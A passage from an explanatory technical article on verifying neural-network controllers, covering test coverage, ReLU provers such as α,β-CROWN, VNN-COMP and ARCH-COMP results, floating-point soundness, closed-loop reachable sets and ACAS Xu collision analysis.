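| Model predictive (plans ahead by optimisation) | 6 | 0 |
| Linear-quadratic (weighted sum of the plant's state) | 4 | 1 |
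| State-based | 3 | 1 |
| Conditional logic | 7 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning (a network trained by reward) | 23 | 0 |
| Other neural networks | 3 | 2 |
| Fuzzy logic | 5 | 2 |

All 23 reinforcement-learning models use the same standard Simulink template, as the researchers acknowledge, so they are closer to one design than to 23 independent ones. If we exclude them, half of the remaining AI-enabled controllers have a limiting block, a higher share than among the traditional controllers. If we also exclude the PID controllers, only two of the remaining 20 traditional models have one. The overall difference therefore comes largely from comparing PID controllers with a single reinforcement-learning template.

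A count of limiting blocks can also be too low or too high. Model predictive controllers usually enforce limits inside their optimisation, and a network can cap its output with a final clipped ReLU layer. In both cases, there may be no separate limiting block to count. However, an engineer who builds a ReLU from ordinary blocks might use a saturation block with a lower limit of 0, which would be counted even though it enforces no safety limit.

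The study supports the claim that the standard template for reinforcement learning has no block that limits the network's output. This matters because engineers often start from a template. They can easily fix the omission by adding a saturation block after the network, which guarantees the limit and gives them a block to link the requirement to.

Reviewers may not notice when the limiting block is missing. In a survey by Yusuf and Gaaloul, 13 people who had experience designing controllers looked at screenshots of 12 of the models. They rated limiting blocks as more essential in the AI-enabled controllers (3.1 out of 5) than in the traditional ones (2.5), although the blocks were rarer in the AI-enabled controllers. The researchers suspect that participants mistook other signal-processing blocks for limits. Only five of the 13 recognised that one controller, for a steam condenser, contained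 a neural network, because the surrounding blocks looked conventional.

In both groups of models, around 70% of the controller's blocks were subsystems, ports and similar structure, and the control law itself took up little space. Replacing a control law with a network can therefore leave most of the diagram largely unchanged. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025), made a closer comparison, using eight systems that each had a traditional and a reinforcement-learning version. The learned versions had 25.7% more core blocks and 20.5% more connections on average. The extra blocks give a reviewer more to read, but the count doesn't show whether they correspond to any requirement.

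### Why test coverage says little about a network

Engineers judge tests of ordinary software partly by coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that the tests have run. Coverage is informative because someone wrote each branch for a particular case. If no test takes the cruise controller from active to standby, the tests will miss any fault in that transition. Coverage can also reveal parts of a program that don't correspond to any requirement, like the pitch-rate limit in the autopilot example, because tests written from the requirements may never run them.

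A network's code has almost no branches, so researchers measure test coverage by the activity of the network's units instead, as *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) explains. The first such measure, neuron coverage, appeared in 2017 with the testing tool DeepXplore. It is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test.

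The cruise controller's throttle limit shows how little this can guarantee. Its formula, ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1), is a network with two units. Suppose training went wrong and produced this instead:

```
throttle = 3 × ReLU(u) − 5 × ReLU(u − 1)
```

A test with u = −1 correctly gives 0, with both units off. A test with u = 2 correctly gives 6 − 5 = 1, with both units on. Both tests pass, and coverage is complete because every unit has been both on and off. But at u = 1 the network outputs 3, which is three times full throttle.

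In larger networks, the combinations of active units matter more than the individual units. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which allows up to 2^300 on/off combinations, a 91-digit number. Many can't occur, but the network may follow a different linear formula in each one that can. A few tests might therefore switch every unit both on and off but try only a few of the formulas.

Researchers have proposed many refinements. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes measures that count the most active units in each layer, combinations of units, clusters of outputs and paths through several layers. One measure, NeuraL Coverage, is based on how much the units' outputs vary and how they correlate with each other. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that NeuraL Coverage isn't a coverage criterion. Its value has no upper bound,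 so there is no 100% for the tests to reach.

Another approach, surprise adequacy, ignores the network's structure. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a measure of how much the network's behaviour on a test input differs from its behaviour on the training data. This seems more useful for a controller, because it can show that the tests contain nothing unfamiliar. Like the other measures, it isn't connected to the requirements. Nearly every test uses nearly every weight, so a network has no unused part that could reveal an unintended function.

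### Training examples as a specification

Engineers usually develop safety-critical systems by dividing the system's requirements into requirements on each component, then showing that each component meets its own. Claviere, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, argue that this fails for a neural network because its training data are only a "pointwise, non-comprehensive specification". The data give the right output only for certain inputs, so two networks can match every example and still give different advisories for other inputs.

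The ten ACAS Xu properties fill in a small part of these gaps, so the requirements can be partly divided. For 40 of the 45 networks, only properties 1 to 4 apply, and they cover about 0.02% of the possible inputs by volume. Real encounters aren't spread evenly over the inputs, so the share of actual encounters covered could be higher or lower. Property 7 does cover the whole input range of its network, but it failed.

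MathWorks says it aims to verify that the networks correctly reproduce the lookup tables, but none of the ten properties refers to the tables. The tables have a finite number of entries, so engineers could check each one by running the networks on it. For inputs between entries, they would first have to choose an interpolation rule to define the correct output, and MathWorks notes that a badly chosen rule can cause collisions.

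MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Network Using Adaptive Mesh* examines how one of the networks behaves between the examples. It fixes both speeds, sets the distance to 15,000 feet, and lets the two angles take any value. The prover divides this slice into 45,565 boxes of various sizes and tries to prove that the advisory is the same throughout each box. It succeeds for boxes covering 99% of the slice, and the rest contains the boundaries between advisories.

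This proof shows that the network is consistent, not that it is correct. For each box, the prover treats the network's own advisory at the centre as the right answer, so a network that consistently gave wrong advisories would pass. A person can still use the map of the slice to look for possible errors. MathWorks points out a small region where the network advises a strong right turn, enclosed by regions of "weak right" and "clear of conflict", and says that the network may not be trustworthy there. The region could be an error from training, or it could reproduce something in the tables.

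For ACAS Xu, an engineer can settle what the network should have done by looking up the nearest table entries. There is no such table for a network that has learned to steer from recordings of human drivers, so someone has to decide what the car should have done in a situation that nobody recorded.

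## How properties of a trained network are proved

MathWorks' prover settled 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu properties, although nobody can say what any one of the 13,305 numbers in each network is for. A prover requires only the weights, the rules for combining them and a precise property, all of which an engineer can supply for a network that no reviewer could explain.

The property has two parts, a region X of inputs and a condition C on the output of the network f:

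```
for every x in X:  C( f(x) )
```

For ACAS Xu, the input set X is a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each of the five inputs. The condition C might be that "clear of conflict" doesn't have the highest score. The prover searches the box for an input that violates C, and the property is true if none exists. These networks store nothing between steps, so the prover doesn't need to check sequences of inputs or use k-induction.

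The ReLU units make the proof difficult. Once we know which of them are on, the network reduces to one linear formula, and we can use linear programming to check quickly whether any input in the box breaks the condition. But each additional unit doubles the number of on/off combinations, so an ACAS Xu network can have up to 2^300.

### Splitting into cases

Reluplex, the prover that Katz and colleagues built in 2017, delays splitting a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases for as long as it can. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables and at first ignores the rule that connects them. The simplex method, a common algorithm for linear programming, then finds values that satisfy all the other constraints. If a unit ends up with an input of −2 and an output of 3, Reluplex changes one of the two values to fit the rule and continues the search. It splits a unit only if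 that unit keeps breaking the rule, and many units are never split.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, also records which combinations of unit states it has ruled out. If it finds that no counterexample can have units 4 and 17 both on, it skips every combination with both on, which is a quarter of all combinations.

### Bounding the output

The alternative is to follow ranges through the network, as abstract interpretation does for a block diagram. Take a network with two units:

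```
y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),   x between −1 and 1
```

The output y is the absolute value of x, so it is never more than 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each of the two terms between 0 and 1, and so bounds their sum between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove that y ≤ 1, because the intervals don't record that one of the terms is always 0. In a deep network, the overestimate usually grows from layer to layer.

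CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps x in the formula. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. When the input z of a ReLU runs from −1 to 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which meets the ReLU at both ends. Substituting x and −x for z gives:

```
ReLU(x)   ≤  (x + 1)/2
ReLU(−x)  ≤  (1 − x)/2
y         ≤  (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2  =  1
```

The x cancels, and the proof is complete without any cases.

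The lower line can be a × z for any slope a between 0 and 1. If both units use the same slope, x cancels again and the bound is y ≥ 0, which is exact. If the first unit uses 1 and the second uses 0, the bound is y ≥ x, which allows y to be −1. Both bounds are sound, but only the first is useful. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that current provers tune these slopes with gradient methods, which make small adjustments like those used to train a network. The tuned version is called α-CROWN, after the slopes.

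### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a prover can divide the region and bound each part separately. If we split the example at x = 0, intervals alone are enough. From 0 to 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1. From −1 to 0 it is the other way round. So y ≤ 1 in both halves.

The badly trained throttle network from the discussion of test coverage is a harder case. Its output, 3 × ReLU(u) − 5 × ReLU(u − 1), peaks at 3 when u = 1. Suppose u can be anything from −1 to 2, and an engineer wants to prove that the output stays below 3.5:

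| Method | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 6 |
| Linear bounds with the best slope (0.4) | 4 |
| Split at u = 1, then intervals | 6 |
| Split at u = 1, then linear bounds | 3 |

Only the last method succeeds. The second unit is off when u is below 1, and when u is above 1 both units are on and the output is exactly 5 − 2u. If the engineer instead tries to prove that the output is at most 1, as the car requires, the prover returns a counterexample such as u = 1.

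Splitting the inputs works well for ACAS Xu, where halving all five ranges gives 32 boxes. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving all their ranges would give 2^3072 boxes. For such networks, provers usually split on a ReLU instead, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Simple linear bounds can't make full use of this split. In the throttle network, the second unit is off only when u is at most 1, but the bound for that case still covers the whole range up to 2 and is therefore 6.

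β-CROWN adds the missing condition to the formula. In this case 1 − u is never negative, so adding a positive multiple of it can only raise the bound, which therefore stays sound:

```
3 × ReLU(u)  ≤  2(u + 1) + 2(1 − u)  =  4
```

The second 2 is the multiplier β, which the prover tunes together with the slopes. Recalculating the upper line for the smaller range, −1 to 1, then lowers the bound to 3. The prover α,β-CROWN combines these steps and runs them on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once.

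### The verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared network provers every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often one or two minutes. In the 2025 round, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the main track, or 95% (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

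The 2026 round had 24 benchmarks in its main track, with 3,373 instances. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results:

| Tool | Instances solved | Share | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
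| Bright | 2,048 | 61% | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 59% | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 53% | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 50% | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 46% | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 41% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 17% | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 8% | 955 |

Some tools entered only about half of the benchmarks, which lowers their share. The wrong answers include both false proofs and counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. Agate has so many partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. SuperSimple is minimal by design. It searches for a counterexample, tries linear bounds and then stops, so its 46% roughly indicates how many instances are easy.

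The 94% is a biased estimate of the chance that a prover will settle a property of a new network. It may be too high because the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and teams may tune their tools to each one. But several benchmarks also leave out instances that simple methods can solve, which lowers the figure.

As with Simulink diagrams, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for the largest network, an image classifier, though some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. It solved only 123 of 200 instances for two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Transformers multiply signals by one another, which is also why provers failed on the Lockheed Martin control-surface model.

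In ReLU networks, much depends on how many units can switch within the region. A benchmark called Relusplitter demonstrates this by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. Suppose the input z of a unit always lies between 2 and 4. The unit is always on and needs no split. It can be replaced by two units that do switch:

```
z  =  ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z) + 3
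```

In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the Relusplitter instances. In 2026, both it and Vibecheck solved all 120 in that year's set.

These results are encouraging for neural network controllers, which are often small. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, proving 139 and finding violations in 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds for each of the 45 proofs of property 1, whereas some proofs in the original work took days. The totals imply that property 2 is true for both networks on which MathWorks' prover ran out of time. Katz and colleagues had reported one more violation than the totals allow, so either Reluplex gave a wrong result or the two versions of the property differ slightly.

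### Why no prover is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, and in this case the solution is a counterexample. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it, so a fast method for verifying ReLU networks would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

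The best-known NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". To turn this into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The example clause fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and one ReLU detects this:

```
ReLU(c − a − b)  =  1 if the clause fails, otherwise 0
```

Each clause has a unit that outputs 1 if the clause fails, and the sum of these outputs is the number of failed clauses. For each variable, the network adds the term x − ReLU(2x − 1), which penalizes any value strictly between 0 and 1. The network's output is then always above 0 exactly when no choice of values satisfies every clause, so a prover that was fast on every network could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

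The competition includes 100 networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables. The right answers are known in advance, so the networks are used to catch faulty provers. Four tools solved all 100 networks in 2026.

Until October 2026, many computer scientists also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables n. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it that month, and both companies checked the result with Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Arguments that network verification must take exponential time can therefore no longer rely on the hypothesis.

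NP-completeness is unaffected, because it follows from translations like the one above, not from the hypothesis. Nobody has shown whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size. The new running time can still exceed every such power, and it doesn't carry over directly to networks, because describing a network's arithmetic as a 3-SAT problem takes far more variables than the network has units.

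The result doesn't speed up today's provers either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that its algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer could store such a problem.

### Proofs that don't hold for the running network

A proof about a network can be wrong because of rounding or because of a bug in the prover.

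Many provers reason about exact numbers, but the product computes with rounded ones. Consider this network, for x between 0 and 1.5:

```
output = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216
```

In exact arithmetic the output is x, so a prover would correctly conclude that it never exceeds 1.6. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart. When x is 1.5, the sum rounds up to 16,777,218 and the output is 2. Training is unlikely to produce such a constant, but a dishonest supplier could hide one in a network, and the proof would not detect it.

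With ordinary weights, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when a property holds by a very small margin. Engineers who need a throttle command to stay below 0.9 can allow for these errors by proving that it stays below 0.89, provided they have a bound on the rounding error.

The prover's own calculations are rounded too. A tool can account for this by rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so that the true value always stays between them. PyRAT's developers say that it allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. In their description for 2026, they don't say the same of graphics processors, which they also use for large networks.

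In 2025 the organisers discovered that the same counterexample could break a property on one computer and not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, first requiring an exact violation and then accepting outputs within one millionth of one:

| Tool | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
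| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

SobolBox samples the network and is not claimed to be sound, and NNV has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The increases for the other tools are harder to judge. One benchmark that year, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN reported a counterexample for all 50 of its properties, while CORA reported proofs of 18 and NeuralSAT of 12. The organisers gave points for both answers under the exact check, but counted all 30 proofs as wrong under the tolerant check.

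A tolerance doesn't settle which tool is right because, as Ladner and colleagues point out, a property can be true as written and false once the limits are relaxed. In 2026 the organisers therefore required an exact violation before they would count another tool's proof as wrong. A counterexample that fell short of a violation by up to 0.0001 in the output still earned points, but didn't count against a proof. The organisers accept that some borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

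For a product, the safest approach is to prove the property of the C code itself, including its rounding and order of additions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network provers cannot rule out faults in that code. It presents 912 verification problems in plain C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and uses them to test eight general-purpose software verifiers.

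### Bugs in provers, and proofs that can be checked

The competition counts a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. Under this rule, ACT, from the University of New South Wales, got a perfect score on the vision transformer benchmark by reporting proofs for all 200 instances. No other tool managed more than 123. The benchmark's makers had removed most of the instances with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose an unsound prover. ACT's 200 proofs may well include false ones, given that it solved only 49 of 200 instances on a benchmark of more conventional image networks and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

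Vibecheck, which came second, raises a different concern about trust. Two people at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's AI coding tool, Claude Code, write it over two months. It gave no wrong answers in the main track, but engineers who want to rely on a prover like this may find its code no easier to review than the network.

They wouldn't need to review it if the prover produced a proof that a much smaller program could check. For the claim that |x| ≤ 1, the proof could be a list of two cases:

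| Case | Output in this case | Reason it is at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | y = x | x ≤ 1 |
| x ≤ 0 | y = −x | x ≥ −1 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the reason given for each one is valid. For a larger network, each case comes with a list of multipliers. The checker multiplies the constraints by them and confirms that the sum rules out a violation. It can do this in exact fractions, regardless of how the prover found the multipliers. If a bug in the prover produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it.

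Checkable proofs have drawbacks. A long search can produce a proof with a huge list of cases, and a proof in exact fractions still applies only to the ideal network, not the one that rounds. Researchers have built provers that produce checkable proofs, and Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues both name requiring them as a long-term goal. The competition does not require them yet, so readers of its results table mostly have to trust that the tools are correct.

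### Robustness is weaker than correctness

Even a flawless proof is worth only as much as its property. In about two thirds of the 2026 main-track instances, the property is some form of robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the network's classification. For an image x0 and a small number ε, it reads:

```
for every x within ε of x0 in each pixel value:  class(x) = class(x0)
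```

A network that labels every picture "frog" satisfies this property for every image. Benchmark makers can rule that network out by choosing images whose correct label they know, but the proof still covers only pictures very close to each chosen image. For a small colour picture with ε = 1/255, that region is less than one part in 10^6,000 of all possible pictures. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately uses the word "properties" instead of "specifications" for what these provers check. This seems right, since a specification would also have to cover the pictures in between.

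The region can also contain inputs that never occur. In the competition's largest benchmark, safeNLP, each property concerns a sentence and its rewordings. Another program turns each of them into a list of 30 numbers, and the region is the smallest box that contains all the lists. α,β-CROWN found violations in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces.

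Most controllers should respond to changes in their input, so requiring an unchanged output would be wrong. A cruise controller should adjust the throttle when the speed changes, but not too strongly. In the hand-designed cruise controller, a difference of 0.1 m/s in measured speed changes the command by at most 0.05 in a single step. An engineer could require a learned replacement to keep this change within 0.06. Another sensible property is monotonicity, which means that a lower measured speed never leads to less throttle when everything else is equal.

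Both properties compare two runs of the same network. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for properties, was released in 2026 and can express such comparisons directly, which version 1.0 could not. However, a network that kept the throttle at 0.17 at every speed would satisfy both properties, even though the car would slow down going uphill.

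## Proving that the network and the machine it steers stay safe together

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single output of a network, but a collision depends on a series of outputs and on how the aircraft responds to them. A network could satisfy property 3, which forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead, and the aircraft could still collide because it turns too slowly.

A very simple plant has the same problem. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and u the correction that a network outputs at each step:

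```
u  = −x
x′ = x + b × u  =  (1 − b) × x
```

Here x′ is the distance at the next step, and b measures how strongly the car responds. A network prover can show that u always points back towards the centre. If b is 0.5, the distance halves at each step, but if b is 2.5, every correction overshoots and leaves the car 1.5 times as far out on the other side. The network and its proved property are the same in both cases, so a proof of safety has to account for how the car responds.

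### Reachable sets

A closed-loop prover follows every possible run at once. It starts with the set of allowed starting states and repeatedly works out where the loop can go next:

```
R(0)      =  all starting states
R(t + 1)  =  all states that the loop can reach in one step from R(t)
```

Akinwande and colleagues state the two usual requirements in terms of R(t), the reachable set at step t. An "avoid" requirement holds if no R(t) up to a horizon T contains an unsafe state. A "reach" requirement holds if every run enters a goal region by step T.

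Provers can rarely compute these sets exactly, so they compute over-approximations, which are larger sets that contain the true ones. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, neither does the true one. If the larger set lies entirely inside the goal at some step, every run is in the goal at that step. If it includes unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the machine may never reach those states.

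Most reachable-set proofs cover only a fixed number of steps, so a proof up to step 50 doesn't cover step 51. But if a later set fits inside an earlier one, the loop can never leave the sets computed so far. If the car in the example has b = 0.5 and starts within 1 m of the centre, it is within 0.5 m after one step, which proves that it stays within 1 m forever. Barrier certificates extend this idea to more complicated loops.

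### Why the bounds grow

With b = 0.5 and x between −1 and 1, the true range after ten steps is about ±0.001. A simple prover might bound the network first, find that u is also between −1 and 1, and combine the two ranges to conclude that x + 0.5u is between −1.5 and 1.5. This includes the case x = 1 and u = 1, in which the car is too far right and the network steers it further right. The network never does this, but the prover doesn't track which u goes with which x. The next step starts from ±1.5, and after ten steps the bound is about ±58.

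Linear bounds can avoid the problem because they keep x in the formula. A ReLU network can compute −x as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). Using the line (1 − x)/2 above the first term and the line x below the second gives:

```
u   ≤  (1 − x)/2 − x     =  0.5 − 1.5x
x′  =  x + 0.5u          ≤  0.25 + 0.25x  ≤  0.5
```

This bound is exact, though only because the lower line has the best possible slope:

| Method | Range after 1 step | Range after 10 steps |
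|---|---|---|
| True behaviour | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |
| State and command bounded separately | ±1.5 | ±58 |
| Joint linear bounds, lower slope 0.5 | ±0.75 | ±0.056 |
| Joint linear bounds, lower slope 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |

When a plant has several states, the shape the prover uses to store sets can add further error. Suppose the plant turns a square of states by 45 degrees at each step, and the prover stores every set as an upright box. The smallest upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the prover's box is 16 times too wide in each direction.

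Zonotopes avoid this by describing a set with shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. In the lane example, x = α and u = −α, which preserves the link between them, so x + 0.5u = 0.5α. Rotating a zonotope only changes the coefficients of the symbols, so the set doesn't have to be enlarged. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of symbols, which lets them describe curved sets.

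A Taylor model writes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error range. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, it can replace sin x with x − x³/6 and an error of at most 0.00026. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats a linear plant and its network as one formula and bounds how far the next state can extend in several chosen directions. These bounds form a many-sided shape that can fit the possible next states more closely than a box.

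### What the provers can settle

An annual competition compares tools for verifying closed-loop systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the 12 benchmarks that five tools tried in 2025. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) says that four of those tools got almost the same results on these benchmarks in 2026. No network in the benchmarks has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers. The plants evolve in continuous time, and most of the analyses hold the network's command fixed between samples.

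In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools, including their own, CLIPPER, on 12 instances from nine of these benchmarks. They replaced the continuous plants with discrete-time versions.

| Task | States in the plant | Time covered | Tools that proved it in 2026, out of four | CLIPPER, step-by-step plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control keeps a safe distance | 6 | 5 s | 4 | Proved |
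| Cart on a spring stays within limits | 4 | 20 s | 3 | Proved |
| Cart reaches a goal (two networks) | 4 | 5 s | 4 | Requirement fails |
| Unicycle reaches a goal | 4 | 10 s | 3 | Proved |
| Pendulum stays within an angle | 2 | 1 s | 3 | Requirement fails |
| Rotating body avoids an unsafe state | 6 | 3 s | 3 | Proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches a goal (two networks) | 4 | 6 s | 2 for one network, 4 for the other | Proved |
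| Aeroplane stays within limits | 12 | 2 s | Requirement fails | Requirement fails |
| Quadrotor reaches its altitude | 12 | 5 s | 2 | Not settled |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | 4 | 40 s | 0 | Not settled |

CLIPPER handled ten of the twelve instances. It certified six of the eight whose requirements hold and computed reachable sets for the four whose requirements fail. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, came second with eight. None of the six tools handled the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft.

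However, tools can now verify the quadrotor in continuous time. CORA did so in 33 seconds in 2026. CROWN-Reach, which combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, took 58 minutes after dividing the starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could verify it only for a starting range 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, a trillionth of the original volume.

The docking spacecraft has only four state variables and a nearly trivial plant, but nobody has proved that it obeys its speed limit from every starting state. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the limit, which depends on the square root of a sum of squares. The margin is also very small. In the worst starting state, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so a bound that overestimates the speed by 2% exceeds the limit from the start. JuliaReach proved the requirement after halving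 the range of starting speeds.

The way a network is trained can make a proof much easier. The obstacle benchmark has two networks of the same size, one trained in the usual way on single states and the other on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the requirement for the first network and 2 seconds for the second.

### The plant was harder than the network

CLIPPER encloses each nonlinear part of the plant between linear functions, which gives the plant the same form as a network. It can then bound several time steps as if they were one large network. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, either by fixing a ReLU unit as on or off or by dividing the range of a state at any time step.

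On the competition benchmarks, CLIPPER never split a unit. Most of the looseness in the bounds came from the plant. In the unicycle's network, for example, only 7 of the 500 units could switch during the first pass. Replacing these networks with readable formulas would therefore have saved little work. That may change with larger networks, but for small controllers the main obstacle is the plant, as it is for ordinary controllers.

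The shape of the sets also affected the running time. CLIPPER represents each reachable set as an upright box, but the unicycle's changing heading rotates the set. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CLIPPER took 79 seconds on the unicycle, while CORA, which uses zonotopes, took 13. An older prover that encodes every case exactly took four and a half hours.

### Small starting sets and short horizons

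The starting sets in these proofs are often tiny. The unicycle starts in a square 0.05 units wide, with its heading known to within 0.01 radians and its speed to within 0.01. Covering a 10 by 10 area and every heading would take about 25 million such boxes for each band of speeds. At CORA's 2026 time of 8 seconds per box, verifying one band would take over six years on one machine.

Longer horizons are difficult to verify because every step adds error. In the cart-pole benchmark, where a cart balances a pole, the controller issues a new command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 commands in all. CORA proved the benchmark's requirement only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each dimension, which leaves 2.6% of the volume.

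A short horizon can also make a requirement too easy. In the cruise control benchmark, the car in front begins to brake, and the network has to keep a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools proved this in 2026, the fastest in 0.12 seconds. After those five seconds, the car in front is still moving at about 23 m/s. Even from the worst starting state, a controller that just held its car's speed would still have a gap of about 67 m, and the required gap is 52 m. That controller would therefore pass, although it would break the requirement within the next two seconds.

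### ACAS Xu in the closed loop

A closed-loop proof for ACAS Xu would be more useful than another proof for a unicycle model. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023) proposed the system as a competition benchmark, but the 2025 and 2026 rounds did not include it. Several studies have verified encounters from small sets of starting positions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to cover the whole operating range.

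They made the task as easy for the system as they could. In their model, the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A system that fails under these conditions is not safe in real use, where it also has to cope with noise, slow pilots and intruders that turn.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and vertical motion. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and repeated this second by second until either no earlier position was possible or they reached an encounter that began outside the system's range.

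At each step, the researchers needed to know which advisories the networks would have given. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid and ran the networks on the grid points, so they did not need a network prover. This works for a network of any size, as long as it has few inputs, but a proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way. Counterexamples don't have this limitation, because the researchers can replay them on the original system.

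The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also led to collisions. In one case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the networks advised a turn that took the aircraft back into it. In another case, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

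Some of the collisions may not be the networks' fault. In one, a fast intruder came into range and the system advised a turn at once, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest changing the design, with either a longer range or an advisory not to turn. They did not test the original lookup tables on these encounters, so the study doesn't show whether the tables would have done better.

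Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so the researchers restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They then used a finer grid and proved the rounded system safe. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The result doesn't extend far, because they found a collision at 964 feet per second.

Even this proof has a gap, because it checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

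These networks passed all nine of MathWorks' simulated encounters and most of the single-output property checks, but neither result pointed to the case where the aircraft turned back into the intruder's path.

### A proof about equations

All these results depend on the fourth claim in the case for model-based design, that the model of the plant is true or close enough. The competition's models are not meant to be accurate. Its aeroplane has a mass of 1 and flies in a gravity of 1, and the network sets the forces on it directly, without wings or control surfaces. The model is adequate for comparing tools, but a proof about it would be little evidence that a real aircraft is safe.

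Even small changes to a model can reverse the result of verification. In 2026, three tools proved that the single pendulum meets its requirement if the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The tool immrax, which models the network as updating continuously, found a run that violates the requirement. The requirement also fails in the step-by-step version of the model that Akinwande and colleagues used.

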